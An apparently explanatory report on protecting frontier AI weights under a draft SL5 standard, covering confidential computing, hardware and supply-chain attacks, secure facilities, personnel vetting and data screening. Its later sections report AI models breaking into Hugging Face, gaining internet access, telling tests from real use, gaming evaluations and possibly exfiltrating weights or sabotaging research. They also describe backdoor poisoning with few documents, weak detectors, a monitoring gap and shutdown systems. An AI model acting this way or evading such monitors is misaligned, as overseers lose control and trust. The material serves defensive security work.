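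Encrypting traffic between accelerators slows training, and this slowdown is harder to remove. A 10 to 13 percent loss in throughput would lengthen a 60-day run by seven to nine days, which a leading developer might accept. Saving checkpoints could lengthen the run further, because transfers between the CPU and the accelerator were 15 to 19 times slower in confidential mode. An inference service rarely makes such transfers once its weights are loaded, but a training run may make them at every checkpoint.

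Asad and Grunseid tested eight accelerators in one machine and did not measure traffic between machines, which they expect to be harder to protect efficiently. The largest training runs use tens of thousands of accelerators across many racks, so the 10 to 13 percent figure may not hold for them.

### Attackers who can touch the hardware

Confidential computing mainly protects against people who control the host's software. Encrypted links also help against someone who taps a cable, but manufacturers generally don't claim to stop invasive attacks on the machine itself. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a guide to AMD's version of the technology, explains that customers have to trust whoever houses the hardware not to attack it physically. In a cloud, that is usually the same company whose software confidential computing is meant to protect them from.

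Three recent research projects, TEE.Fail, Battering RAM and BadRAM, show that this limit matters in practice. They defeated protections in current confidential-computing designs by interfering with a server's memory. The attacks need specialized equipment and physical access to the machine. Manufacturers can fix some of these problems without a new chip. AMD, for example, responded to BadRAM by adding a memory check at startup and including the result in the attestation report.

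These CPU-side attacks could also weaken the accelerator's protection. *C8s* (2026), a design for running protected workloads in a cluster, anchors attestation in the CPU and includes the accelerator's evidence in a combined report. If an attacker can make a compromised CPU look genuine, the owner may send the weights to a machine the attacker controls.

Confidential computing is useful against a remote intruder or a dishonest administrator who never enters the building. It gives much less assurance against a technician with time alone at a server, or a state that controls the site. Secure weight modules are meant to resist these attackers, but they are years away.

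Some attackers may learn secrets without opening the hardware, by measuring a chip's power use or electromagnetic signals. IAPS thinks today's AI hardware is probably poorly defended against this, and notes that independent researchers can't easily check because the designs are secret. NVIDIA restricts precise timers in confidential mode to make one related kind of leak harder, but that does not stop someone from picking up electromagnetic signals with an antenna near the rack.

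### A supply chain with few suppliers

All these protections fail if someone has altered the chip before it arrives. The draft SL5 standard relies here on SP 800-161, a NIST guide that tells buyers to list their suppliers by importance, assess each one, and pass security requirements down to subcontractors. The guide also tells buyers to inspect parts for tampering and use several suppliers where they can.

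These remedies work best when a buyer can choose among vendors, but AI hardware has few, as the Foundation for American Innovation noted. A developer that dislikes NVIDIA's answers to a security questionnaire cannot easily switch, because it would have to adapt its software to different chips and wait for a rival to supply tens of thousands of them. Many rivals also depend on NVIDIA's manufacturer, the Taiwanese company TSMC.

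Using several suppliers can make theft easier. If two kinds of accelerator each hold the weights, an attacker has to defeat only one of them, rather than both as with two encryptors in a row. If each kind has a 5 percent chance of containing a flaw that the attacker can use, and the flaws are independent, the chance that at least one is vulnerable is almost 10 percent. A second supplier protects availability better than secrecy, because it helps the company keep running if the first one fails.

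Inspection has limits too. The draft calls for developers to test a sample of accelerators before accepting a delivery, to confirm that they block the host from accessing their memory, produce valid attestation and reject unsigned firmware. These tests should find a feature that does not work, but are less likely to find a few altered chips. If an attacker has tampered with ten accelerators out of 100,000, a random sample of 1,000 has only about a 10 percent chance of including one. X-rays may reveal an extra part on a circuit board, but probably not a small change among the 336 billion transistors of a Rubin accelerator.

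The US Defense Department's Trusted Foundry program accredits companies that make chips for sensitive government work. Private companies can use it only if they have a government contract. Accredited plants mostly make older kinds of chips, so they could not replace the factories that make leading accelerators. The program might help with simpler parts, such as the device that limits outgoing data.

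A large developer can instead help design its own accelerator, as Google does with its TPUs. This gives it access to the design and a say in the security features. It still has to trust the factory, the design software and the suppliers of other parts, some of which come from China. IAPS wants governments to map those parts and move their production to more trusted places, which few companies could do alone.

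### Evidence that the chips will be ready by 2028

Thiergart and colleagues do not know whether suitable accelerators will be available by their target of 2028 or 2029. New security hardware takes years to develop, so a chip installed in 2028 is probably already in design. The most useful early evidence would be a chip maker's public commitment to deliver accelerators that protect their own memory without relying on the CPU, with a delivery date and enough detail for outsiders to check.

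Tests on existing hardware could answer other questions sooner:

- A developer could train a large model across many racks in confidential mode and publish the loss of speed, including the time spent on checkpoints.
- Engineers could try to run ordinary training, fine-tuning and research with only approved sequences of operations. If researchers constantly need exceptions, the rule will not last.
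- An independent team with the chip's design documents and physical access to the machine could try to extract weights or forge attestation. A failed attempt by a well-funded team would be better evidence than a feature list.
- Google, Amazon and other chip makers could publish comparable results for their own accelerators.

Good results on Rubin would show that much of the draft is workable, but the chip would still lack tamper protection. If no chip maker has committed to that protection by the end of 2027, a company that wants SL5 in 2028 will have to rely on walls, guards and trusted staff to keep attackers away from the hardware.

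## Whether a company can reproduce government buildings and clearances

A company can follow most government rules for secure buildings, because it can buy steel and hire guards. Security clearances are harder to reproduce, because they depend on files and legal powers that only the government has.

### What the rules for secure rooms require

The National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Technical Specifications for Construction and Management of Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2020) sets out how builders can comply with ICD 705, the US intelligence agencies' directive on these facilities (SCIFs). The specifications are meant to protect secrets from leaking signals, accidental exposure and break-ins.

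The walls of a SCIF run from the true floor to the true ceiling, so nobody can climb over them above a suspended ceiling. SAME (2024), a society of American military engineers, lists plywood, steel mesh and concrete among the materials that builders use to strengthen the walls. Security Magazine reports that any duct larger than 96 square inches needs half-inch steel bars five inches apart, unless one side measures less than six inches.

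The walls must also block sound. At the lower of the two usual ratings, someone outside may faintly hear loud speech but cannot understand it. Guards must respond to an alarm within 15 minutes if staff lock the secrets in approved safes before leaving, or within five minutes if the secrets stay out in the room.

Builders can depart from the specification if the government's accrediting official agrees that the substitute protects at least as well. Some items, such as tested combination locks, may have no acceptable substitute. The official should see the security plans before anyone designs the building, orders materials or signs contracts. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center warns that prefabricated rooms advertised as "built to SCIF standards" may not qualify without changes.

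In the draft SL5 standard, Thiergart and colleagues apply these rules to Red Zones, the secure areas that contain the whole SL5 Network. They replace classified information with protected models and secrets, replace clearances with private vetting, and have the company's own security chief or site security manager accredit the building.

### Applying the rules to a data center

Most SCIFs are offices, while the largest AI data centers use hundreds of megawatts and fill several halls. Some SCIF rules are easy to apply to buildings of that size, but meeting others requires a different design.

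| Requirement | In a typical SCIF | In a large AI data center |
|---|---|---|
| Closed perimeter | One room or floor | Whole halls, with many more openings for pipes and cables |
| Barred ducts | A few air ducts | Practical mainly if water, not outside air, removes the heat |
| Soundproofing | Protects conversations | Matters in offices more than in noisy machine halls |
| Alarm response | 5 or 15 minutes | Probably 5, because staff cannot lock a running cluster in a safe |
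| Shielding | A radio barrier, where the official requires one | A shielded perimeter and, for protected models, shielded racks |
| Protected cables | For unencrypted traffic | For encrypted enclave traffic as well |

Cooling shows how much the design matters. Suppose a site uses 300 megawatts, nearly all of which turns into heat. If outside air removed that heat by warming 10 degrees Celsius, fans would have to move about 25,000 cubic meters of air per second. At five meters per second, that air would need about 5,000 square meters of openings, roughly 80,000 times the size at which a SCIF's ducts need bars.

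Water could carry the same heat at about seven cubic meters per second, through pipes with a combined cross-section of less than four square meters, and an intruder could not crawl through pipes full of water. The densest AI racks need liquid cooling anyway, so a company can seal the hall and put the chillers outside, where maintenance crews can service them without coming near the model weights.

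Repairs are a more lasting problem. If a site has 100,000 accelerators and 3 percent fail each year, technicians replace about eight a day, in addition to failed cables, disks and power supplies. Each repair brings people and new parts into the secure area. A supplier may want a failed component back for analysis, but a part that stores data could still hold pieces of the weights, so the safest choice is often to destroy it and pay for a new one.

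Construction is even harder to control, because a large site may employ thousands of workers. If one worker in 1,000 secretly worked for a foreign state, a crew of 3,000 would have about a 95 percent chance of including at least one such worker. Background checks could lower that risk but not remove it. The company would also need to watch the work and inspect the walls before workers close them up. It could let ordinary crews build the shell and have a smaller, vetted team install the shielding, cables and racks.

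The government's specification has sections on how to buy, transport and store construction materials securely for SCIFs abroad, but its chapter on ordinary SCIFs in the United States has none. A company that expects a top-priority attack might do better to borrow from the foreign chapters even for a site in Texas, since much of its equipment comes from abroad. It would then have to guard far more deliveries than an embassy does.

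### TEMPEST and shielded racks

Electronic equipment gives off faint radio signals as its currents change, and some of those signals travel along power cables. An attacker with a sensitive receiver may be able to work out what the equipment is processing. The government's rules for preventing this, known as TEMPEST, cover how to test and shield equipment.

The SL5 draft requires shielding around each Red Zone and power equipment that prevents telltale patterns from reaching the supply lines. It bans wireless devices, cameras, microphones and video calls. Inside the weight enclaves, every rack that processes a protected model also needs its own shielded enclosure, which should weaken signals by 100 decibels between 1 kilohertz and 10 gigahertz.

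Every 10 decibels cuts a signal's power to a tenth, so 100 decibels cuts it by a factor of ten billion. The signal's electric field varies with the square root of power, so it falls by a factor of 100,000. If a rack radiated a thousandth of a watt, only a tenth of a trillionth of a watt would escape.

Shielding is difficult over such a wide range of frequencies. At the low end, magnetic fields pass through thin metal, and a copper sheet one millimeter thick absorbs only about 4 decibels at 1 kilohertz. At the high end, signals escape through small gaps, so air vents need a honeycomb of narrow metal tubes. A tube 5 millimeters wide has to be about 16 millimeters long to block 100 decibels at 10 gigahertz. Every power cable needs a filter, and the shield stops working whenever a technician opens the door.

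NSA 94-106, the specification that Thiergart and colleagues cite for racks, goes well beyond ordinary SCIF construction. *SCIF and Radio Frequency Secured Facility Design* (In Compliance Magazine) explains that ICD 705 calls for a radio barrier only where one is necessary, and sets no requirements for shielded doors, filters or vents. Builders often put the barrier between two layers of drywall, where the screws make holes in it, and such a wall cannot meet NSA 94-106.

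Shielding mainly protects encryption keys and other short secrets that pass through the machine. At one bit per second, an attacker could extract a 256-bit key from a rack's emissions in about four minutes, but the weights are far too large to leak this way. A stolen key could still unlock an encrypted copy of the weights that the thief obtained elsewhere. The draft also gives a more speculative reason for shielding, which is that an advanced model might use its hardware's emissions to communicate.

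A developer might get much of this benefit more cheaply by shielding only the devices that handle keys. But accelerators in the SL5 design also hold keys, so the saving depends on how much information leaks from a real rack. Thiergart and colleagues have not decided whether racks need the full 100 decibels. Measuring a working cluster with good receivers outside the hall would help answer that question.

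### Protected cables and unfinished details

The SL5 draft goes beyond SCIF practice by requiring protected distribution systems, which use hardened and alarmed conduits, even for encrypted enclave traffic. The conduits help protect the traffic if the encryption has a hidden flaw, and they make it harder to record traffic for later decryption or to cut the line.

The draft doesn't make clear which connections the rule covers. Its summary mentions protected systems for "nearby connections", while its detailed text covers all enclave traffic that leaves the Red Zone. If a researcher in San Francisco sent a question to a model in a Texas enclave, the strict reading would require the answer to travel through more than 2,000 kilometers of alarmed conduit, which no company is likely to build. Under the looser reading, encryption alone would protect most of the route.

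Other details that could change the cost of the whole site are still unsettled, so a developer that begins construction now has to guess at them. Thiergart and colleagues have not decided which TEMPEST zone a Red Zone belongs to, or whether an enclave needs its own rack, room or building. They also ask how to separate the power, cooling and fire systems that several Red Zones share.

### How a US clearance works

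A US clearance normally starts with a government job or contract. *The Personnel Vetting Process*, a RAND guide by Walsh, Beaghley and colleagues, explains that an agency has to sponsor the applicant, who must need access to classified information. People cannot apply on their own, and neither can a company that only wants to protect its own secrets.

The applicant completes Standard Form 86 (SF-86), a long questionnaire about past homes and jobs, relatives, foreign contacts, debts, drug use and crimes. Investigators check the answers against records and interview the applicant and people who know them. An adjudicator then weighs the findings against published guidelines on matters such as foreign influence and financial trouble. The guidelines allow for judgment, so a foreign relative or an old debt does not automatically disqualify anyone.

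Agencies used to reinvestigate cleared staff every several years, but ClearanceJobs' *Public Trust Personnel Vetting* (2025) describes a shift to continuous vetting. Automated systems search criminal, financial and other records, and alert officials to a new arrest or a suspicious payment.

A company can imitate the form and the interviews, but it has much less to compare the answers with.

| Evidence | Government | Private company |
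|---|---|---|
| The applicant's own answers | Deliberate lies are a federal crime | Lies can cost the applicant the job |
| Criminal history | National police databases | Mostly public court records, within state limits |
| Money | Credit reports and reports of suspicious transactions | Credit reports, where the law allows |
| Foreign ties | Travel records and intelligence files | Interviews, public records and social media |
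| Lie detectors | Some intelligence agencies use them | Federal law bars most employers from using them on applicants |
| Changes after hiring | Automated alerts from government databases | Repeat checks and monitoring of company systems |

Company background checks differ most from government ones in what they can reveal about foreign ties. If an intelligence agency has seen an applicant meet a foreign spy, the record is probably classified, and a company could interview the applicant's friends for weeks without learning of the meeting.

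### The private substitute

Thiergart and colleagues propose that companies assign every position a Sensitivity Level, from SenL-1 for ordinary company access to SenL-5 for the custodians of protected weights. They describe this as the strongest feasible private approximation of a clearance program. Everyone would fill in a "Private SF-86", and the checks and obligations would increase with the level.

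| Level | Vetting | Obligations at that level |
|---|---|---|
| SenL-1 and SenL-2 | The form and basic checks | Confidentiality agreement; consent to monitoring |
| SenL-3 | Deeper checks | Reports of foreign contacts; limits on second jobs |
| SenL-4 | Verified interviews with the employee and references | Notice of travel; acceptance of two-person approval |
| SenL-5 | As for SenL-4, with the most intensive monitoring | Special rules for custodians; restrictions after leaving the company |

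Companies would repeat the screening every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest. They would also rescreen someone who moved to a more sensitive job or whose behavior raised concern. Between screenings, companies would depend mainly on their own monitoring and on what employees chose to report. If an employee ran up gambling debts a week after a screening and told nobody, the company might not find out for a year.

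The scheme has advantages, though. A company can start it without waiting for an agency, and can include people who would never qualify for a clearance. The company also knows its staff. Colleagues may notice that someone has become angry or secretive long before any sign of it appears in a database, and NIST's discussion of insider threat programs says that such changes precede some insider crimes.

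State law limits what the company can do with that knowledge. Most leading US developers are headquartered in California. Under the state's ICRAA law, an employer that hires an outside firm to investigate someone's character must disclose the nature and scope of the inquiry, get written permission and let the person request a copy of the report. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (2026) quotes Senate testimony by Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage. Lyons argued that these rules can prevent checks for foreign influence, because a company should not share a counterintelligence assessment with its subject.

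Such laws are justified because a false report can cost someone a career, and people can correct an error only if they can see it. California's broader privacy law also gives employees rights over data their employer holds. Illinois requires companies to get written consent before they collect fingerprints or face scans, which many secure doors use. Thiergart and colleagues list monitoring in both states as an open question.

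### Researchers from other countries

Foreign nationals make the problem much larger. Just Security cites an estimate that about 70 percent of leading AI researchers in the United States in 2023 were foreign-born or had studied abroad. Many of them are now US citizens, but those who are not normally cannot get a clearance, although agencies may grant limited access in rare cases.

A company that excluded non-citizens would lose much of its talent, perhaps to competitors in China. It could also break federal law, which generally forbids employers to reject permanent residents because of their citizenship unless a law or government contract requires it. Hiring non-citizens has risks too. A researcher who grew up abroad may have years of history that US records do not cover, and a foreign government may be able to threaten relatives who still live there. The SL5 draft does not yet explain how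 to make checks on non-citizens equivalent to checks on US citizens.

Defense and semiconductor companies have dealt with a version of this problem for decades. Under US export rules, showing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country. Companies manage this with technology control plans, which record who may see what and under which conditions. Just Security recommends that AI developers adopt such plans and judge individuals by their conduct and contacts, such as regular travel to certain countries or continuing business ties there.

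Most employees would need only basic checks. The strictest checks would apply to the few who can move weights or disable a model's safeguards. AI companies would also have to log employees' prompts to internal models and the models' outputs, because a model can produce controlled information that no stored file contains.

This approach suits export control better than defense against a leading intelligence service. A trained spy would avoid suspicious trips and contacts, and might be a US citizen. Plans also cannot solve every legal problem. A company must apply for a separate license for each foreign employee who needs one, and the government's policy is to deny Chinese nationals access to military technology.

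A government decision can also stop these employees from working overnight. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a license to give any foreign national access to its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. The company could not sort its users by nationality, so it suspended both models worldwide and cut off its own foreign staff. The department lifted the order on June 30. A developer that already knew which employees could work on which models might at least have kept its own research going.

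### Two people at a time

Because vetting can fail, the SL5 draft also limits what one person can do alone. Two authorized people must be present in a Red Zone at all times. Operations on protected weights need two approvals, at least one of them from a SenL-5 custodian. The company can enforce this by splitting a cryptographic key so that neither person's part works without the other's.

A two-person rule can greatly reduce the risk from insiders. Suppose 100 people can reach the weights, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of working for an adversary. The chance that at least one does is about 9.5 percent, but the chance that two or more do is only about 0.5 percent. These figures assume that the cases are independent, but a state that knew about the rule could try to recruit a second person or place two agents on the same team, so NIST suggests rotating the pairs.

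The second person also has to understand the work. A guard who watches a technician replace an accelerator may not notice that the new part is different. Reviewers can also start approving requests without checking them, especially if one engineer has to confirm dozens of routine ones a day.

Staffing is the main cost of requiring people to work in pairs. Keeping one pair on duty around the clock takes 336 working hours a week, which is more than eight full-time employees, or about ten with holidays and sick leave. A site that needed ten pairs would need about 100 people. All of them would need SenL-5, the highest level, because only SenL-5 staff may enter a Red Zone unescorted. The rule would therefore increase the number of people with the most trusted status, even though it is meant to reduce trust in individuals.

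Offices raise the same difficulty, because every place with access to the SL5 Network must be in a Red Zone, including any office in San Francisco. Read literally, the draft would require every researcher there to hold SenL-5 or have a constant escort. The SL5 Task Force's *Personnel Screening*, a later wording of a related control, refers instead to people with unescorted access to weight enclaves. The rule may therefore be getting narrower, which would make it much easier to staff.

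### What government help would cost

The later wording also lets companies vet their most trusted staff through either the private levels or a formal partnership with the government. The partnership would give "the strongest assurance" but may need new legal authority. Companies could get the government's help through contracts, shared information or a new law.

The established way for a company to get clearances is through a government contract. An agency that hires a developer for classified work can sponsor clearances for the company and the employees involved. The government then investigates these people with its full powers, under rules that both sides understand. But clearances are for people who need classified information, so they would leave out most of the staff who work only on the company's own models, as well as nearly all foreign nationals.

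The company must also qualify. MITRE's *2025 FAST Study Report* (2026) discusses the difficulties contractors face with company clearances, personnel clearances and foreign ownership. Foreign ownership may matter for AI developers, because some have taken money from foreign state investment funds.

Contracts also give the government influence over the company. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) directs agencies, as far as the law allows, to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. One of those policies is that no company should be able to disable an AI system the military depends on. A developer that objected to how the government used its model could lose its contract and, with it, the basis for its employees' clearances.

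Sharing information would reach more people. The same memorandum directs several agencies to form security partnerships with willing AI companies by early October 2026 and lists "assisting with personnel vetting" as one possible form of help. Just Security suggests that the government keep its secret files and give the company only a recommendation about each employee. This could cover foreign nationals and would spare the company from holding intelligence it could not protect.

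However, a recommendation without reasons is hard to challenge, and most warnings could be wrong. Suppose a company has 5,000 employees, five of whom are spies. If the government's check catches 80 percent of spies and wrongly flags 1 percent of everyone else, it will flag about 54 people, of whom only four are spies. The other 50 could lose access to their work without learning why. Employees with family abroad would probably suffer most.

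According to Horizon's *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*, the NSA's AI Security Center is responsible for building these partnerships. The NSA's director also decides which models count as "covered frontier models" under a separate executive order. A company might hesitate to discuss personnel problems with an agency that also judges its products.

Companies and the government would have to share information with each other for it to be useful. IAPS reports that after a breach in 2023, OpenAI decided that the attacker had acted alone, and it did not notify the authorities. The company may have been right, but an agency with intelligence files would have been better placed to rule out a foreign government's involvement.

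A new law could do the most. Congress could override the parts of state law that obstruct checks for a few sensitive jobs and leave the other protections in place, as Just Security proposes. It could also give companies access to government checks without a classified contract. Nuclear power plant operators already have a similar arrangement, in which they must send workers' fingerprints to the government for an FBI records check before letting anyone into protected areas unescorted, although most of these workers have no clearance.

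The nuclear example shows that the government can help vet private employees who handle no state secrets. But a fingerprint check only finds past crimes, so it would miss a carefully chosen spy, who will have no criminal record. A law that opened intelligence files to these checks would help more, but it would also intrude further on employees' privacy, so Congress would have to define which jobs it covered and how an employee could appeal. Passing such a law would take time, so a company that wants to be ready by 2028 cannot count on it.

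### Testing whether private vetting is enough

The number of spies a company has caught doesn't show how well its vetting works, because the count leaves out the spies it missed. A developer that adopts the five levels should be harder to infiltrate than the average technology company in RAND's estimates, but it needs evidence of how much harder.

With employees' consent, the government could recheck a sample of those a company had already approved. The most useful result would be how many it rejected because of information the company could not have found. If it checked 300 people and rejected none, the company could be about 95 percent confident that the government would reject less than 1 percent of its approved staff on such information, which could still be up to 20 people in a staff of 2,000. The test would also miss any spy unknown to the government.

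Trained testers could cover part of that gap. They could apply for sensitive jobs with invented histories to see how many applications fail, or pose as foreign recruiters to see how many employees report being approached. The company would need legal advice and a few managers who know about the tests, and it should not punish employees who make honest mistakes.

A harder test would assume that vetting has already failed. The company would give one tester real SenL-5 access and several months to get a copy of a decoy model out of the building. If the tester failed, the company could accept some uncertainty about its staff. If the tester succeeded, the company would have to fix its two-person rules and data limits before giving anyone the same access to a real model.

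## Threats carried by training data and by the models themselves

Vetting and two-person rules guard against dishonest people, but two threats can enter a secure facility without a dishonest person's help. A company imports huge amounts of text to train its models, and some of that text may be hostile. A model that can run programs and use the company's systems may also do damage itself. Older standards have terms for both threats, "malicious code" and "insider threat", but the methods they prescribe work poorly here.

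### How few poisoned documents matter

A poisoned document does harm when a model learns from it in training or reads it during a task. A conventional scanner can miss it because the scanner looks for harmful code, and the document may contain no code. Training on a poisoned document can create a backdoor, meaning the model behaves normally until a certain word or phrase, the trigger, appears in its input. A document read during a task may contain instructions that the model follows as if they came from its user.

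In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to teach a model to produce gibberish after a trigger, at every model size they tested. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights, and added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training data. One hundred documents were too few. In the largest model's training data, 250 documents made up only 0.00016 percent of the text. Researchers had previously assumed that an attacker had to control a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1 percent, which is an impractical amount of text for a large model.

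The team found the same pattern in fine-tuning, the later training that shapes a model's behavior. They trained a model to answer harmful requests whenever the trigger appeared. The attack's success depended on the number of poisoned examples and hardly changed when the clean data grew from 1,000 examples to 100,000. Without the trigger, the model did about as well as an unpoisoned one on standard tests, so ordinary testing would probably miss the backdoor.

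These were simple backdoors in fairly small models. Souly and colleagues did not test whether a backdoor from early training survives the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. Further training on clean data weakened one of their backdoors. A subtler fault might also take more examples to teach. Still, the results undermine the hope that a larger training set dilutes poisoned data.

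The attacker also has to get the documents into the training data. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate by Carlini and colleagues that an attacker could alter up to 6.5 percent of Wikipedia's text. Cleaning might remove altered text before training, so *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) follows planted text through collection and filtering, and concludes that it can get into the training data.

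### One dataset's path through the SL5 draft

Suppose a developer wants to train on 100 million public web documents, and an attacker has poisoned 250 of them. Under the draft SL5 standard from Thiergart and colleagues, the dataset would go through four steps:

1. **Staging (AC-4).** The documents arrive on machines that are physically separate from the company's internal systems.
2. **Automated screening (AC-4(15) and SI-3).** NIST's version of AC-4(15) requires a search for "unsanctioned information", such as malicious code. The draft fills in that blank with poisoning attempts and other content designed to compromise a model. Detectors must cover text, images, audio, video and code. The developer decides how suspicious a document has to look, with stricter thresholds for training data. SI-3 adds the routines of antivirus software, including regular updates and alerts.
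3. **Human review (AC-4(9)).** Staff examine documents that the detector flagged or could not judge. They may review all of them or only a sample.
4. **Release.** Documents that pass move to internal systems. The developer keeps samples of any attacks it finds and records which version of the detector screened which data, so that it can scan them again when detectors improve.

If the detector wrongly flags 1 percent of clean documents, about a million will go into quarantine. A reviewer who spent a minute on each would need more than eight working years to read them all. If the detector also catches half of the poisoned documents, reviewers will find about one poisoned document in every 8,000 they read.

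They will never see the other 125, because the detector passed them. The draft's summary seems stricter than its detailed controls, since it requires both automated detection and human review of all external data before use. Applying that requirement literally to this dataset would take more than 800 working years.

A detector that catches half of 250 poisoned documents leaves 125, which is between the 100 that failed in the experiments and the 250 that succeeded. Such a detector doubles the number of documents an attacker needs, and one that catches 99 percent multiplies it by 100. An imperfect detector can therefore help, but only if its catch rate is high.

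### How well detectors work

In recent published tests, detectors caught far less than half of the poisoned examples. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) reports a test of two common filters that look for text that a model rates as improbable. With false alarms limited to 5 percent, one filter caught 2.8 percent of the poisoned examples in one dataset and none in two others. The other also caught few. The model rated the poisoned examples as more probable than the clean ones. A filter designed for this attack could use that difference, but its developer would have to know what to look for.

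*The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports a similar result for 100 poisoned examples among 5,040 harmless ones. The researchers tried three programs that detect unusual text and a language model that judged each example's quality. Most configurations found none of the poisoned examples.

Developers already filter web text for quality, but this may increase the share of poisoned text in what remains. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) reports that one widely known quality filter would keep 42.6 percent of Poison Fountain, a real collection of poisoned text, but only 11.2 percent of ordinary English web pages. The filter rates how well a page is written, which is a poor guide to whether its content is correct.

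These tests cover particular attacks, and leading developers may have better, unpublished detectors. Researchers are also working on new detectors. *TraceGuard* (2026) describes a filter for data that combine text with other media. It tests the filter against attackers who adapt to it, and reports the weaknesses that remained and how much legitimate data the filter discards. A developer needs both results, because a very strict filter could remove so much good data that the model gets worse.

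Screening is even harder for text that a model reads while it works. Guo and Tomlinson describe systems that fetch company documents or database entries before answering a question, and nobody can review that material by hand without delaying the answer. The SL5 Network has no outside connections, so its models could use only documents that had already gone through staging. The draft's procedure would therefore be easier to follow there than in a public service.

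### A mandatory control that no method meets

A developer could install a weak detector and show an assessor that it is in place. But as Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge, nobody can currently show that a detector would stop a leading state. They let the developer set the threshold and require it to invest in better detection, so in practice the developer must make an effort but need not prove that its detector would work.

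In its discussion of SI-3, the control for malicious code, NIST addresses a milder version of this problem. It accepts that scanners will miss some malicious code and directs organizations to other safeguards, including trusted suppliers and monitoring. A model developer could likewise license data from known sources, keep signed copies so that nobody can alter them unnoticed, and limit what the finished model can do. These measures don't detect poisoned data, but they reduce the chance of harm.

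Trusted sourcing is most practical for the smaller datasets used late in training. OpenAI recommends that both AI agents and people check reinforcement learning data, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. The company mainly wants to avoid rewarding bad behavior, but the same review could also find some poisoned examples. Developers have no comparable option for web-scale collections.

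Most of the draft's procedure can be tested, even though detection is weak. An assessor could test the staging area and the quarantine, then plant harmless documents that imitate known attacks and measure how many the detector catches. A standard that required the catch rate and the false alarm rate would be more useful than one that recorded only a pass, which may lead staff to trust data labeled "screened" more than they should.

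Records of past screening are also of limited use because, if a better detector finds a poisoned document after training, deleting the document does not remove what the model learned from it. The developer may have to return to a checkpoint from before the model read the document and repeat everything since. It cannot do this if it has deleted its old checkpoints to prevent theft.

### Why a model is an unusual insider

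A poisoned document that gets through screening can turn a model into an insider threat. Even without an outside attacker, a model can be misaligned, meaning it acts against its developer's intentions. Thiergart and colleagues call misaligned or compromised models "a distinct form of insider threat" that could sabotage research or copy their own weights out of the facility.

The main use case Thiergart and colleagues consider is a developer close to automating AI research, with models that design experiments and do important security work. Such a model could have more access than most employees, yet version 0.1 includes no measures specific to misaligned models. They expect the defenses against states to also address much of the threat from misaligned models, and say that later versions will probably address it more directly.

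The rules for classified systems treat an insider as a person whom officials can vet, deter and punish. These assumptions apply poorly to an AI agent, a model that uses software tools to carry out tasks.

| Safeguard against human insiders | What it assumes | Problem with an AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Background checks | Other people and records can confirm someone's past | Developers have to rely on tests, and behavior in tests may differ from behavior at work |
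| Dismissal and prison | Fear of punishment affects behavior | An agent has no job or freedom to lose |
| Reports of worrying conduct | Colleagues often notice signs before a crime | An agent may show no such signs and can act within minutes |
| Approval by two people | Two people are unlikely to be disloyal at once | Two copies of a model share the same faults |

Testing is the closest substitute for a background check, but it is becoming less reliable. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built for long tasks that failed during limited internal use in ways that earlier tests had not revealed. The company paused access, wrote new tests based on the failures and added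 monitoring before restoring some access.

The two-person rule loses most of its value if one copy of a model checks another, because both copies have the same faults. Suppose a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing a hidden fault that makes it approve a harmful action. The chance that two copies both contain the fault is still 1 in 1,000, compared with 1 in 1,000,000 for two independent reviewers that each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of such a fault. A human or a different model would be a better reviewer, although two models that were trained on the same poisoned web pages might share a backdoor.

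In other ways, models are easier to control than people. A company can record everything an agent does, run it on the same task a thousand times and end its access without notice. It can also inspect the model's internal activity.

### Controls that still work on models

Least privilege (giving each user or program only the access it needs), isolation and logging still apply because they limit or record actions, whatever the reason for those actions. After its models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI reduced standing privileges, isolated untrusted code more strongly and began improving its security logs, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). A federal assessor would recognize these as conventional measures.

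It is harder to decide how much access an AI agent needs than how much a payroll program needs, because the agent's tasks are open-ended. The experts whom Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked detailed permission rules for agents third in importance among AI security projects, and the study of how AI might attack the systems that host it fifth in cost-effectiveness. Some of the paper's authors work for companies that sell related services, although RAND had independent reviewers look for bias.

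According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI paused training of its most capable models in September 2026 after a research model gained limited internet access. OpenAI resumed training on October 1 with tighter security and no internet access during training.

An isolated system is only as secure as the connections it still allows. OpenAI had kept a few for purposes such as logging and authentication. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that OpenAI's testing agents found flaws in almost every one of these services. The restricted link into a weight enclave is also such a connection, so it would need the same kind of hostile testing.

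Logs are useful only if an agent cannot avoid or change them. OpenAI recommends write-once storage for records of agents' activity. But two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, found a weakness in OpenAI's internal system that could have kept hundreds of an agent's actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the groups that it had fixed the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but as of October 22 they had not verified the fixes.

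Someone also has to act on an alarm in time. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of a concern. In the most serious cases, its staff then have 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm or pause the work. An agent that took one action a second could take 3,600 actions in that hour. The monitoring also adds about 20 percent to the cost of the computing it covers.

Once someone decides to stop a job, a central system called Control Room can cut off the model's output within 35 seconds. Raj (2026) explains in *Stopped in 35 secs* that each job needs this system's permission to keep using a model, and that all requests fail if the system goes down. OpenAI put the check where models produce their output because research code changes too often to hold a critical safeguard. Under the draft SL5 standard, a company should similarly suspend a person's access when warning signs appear.

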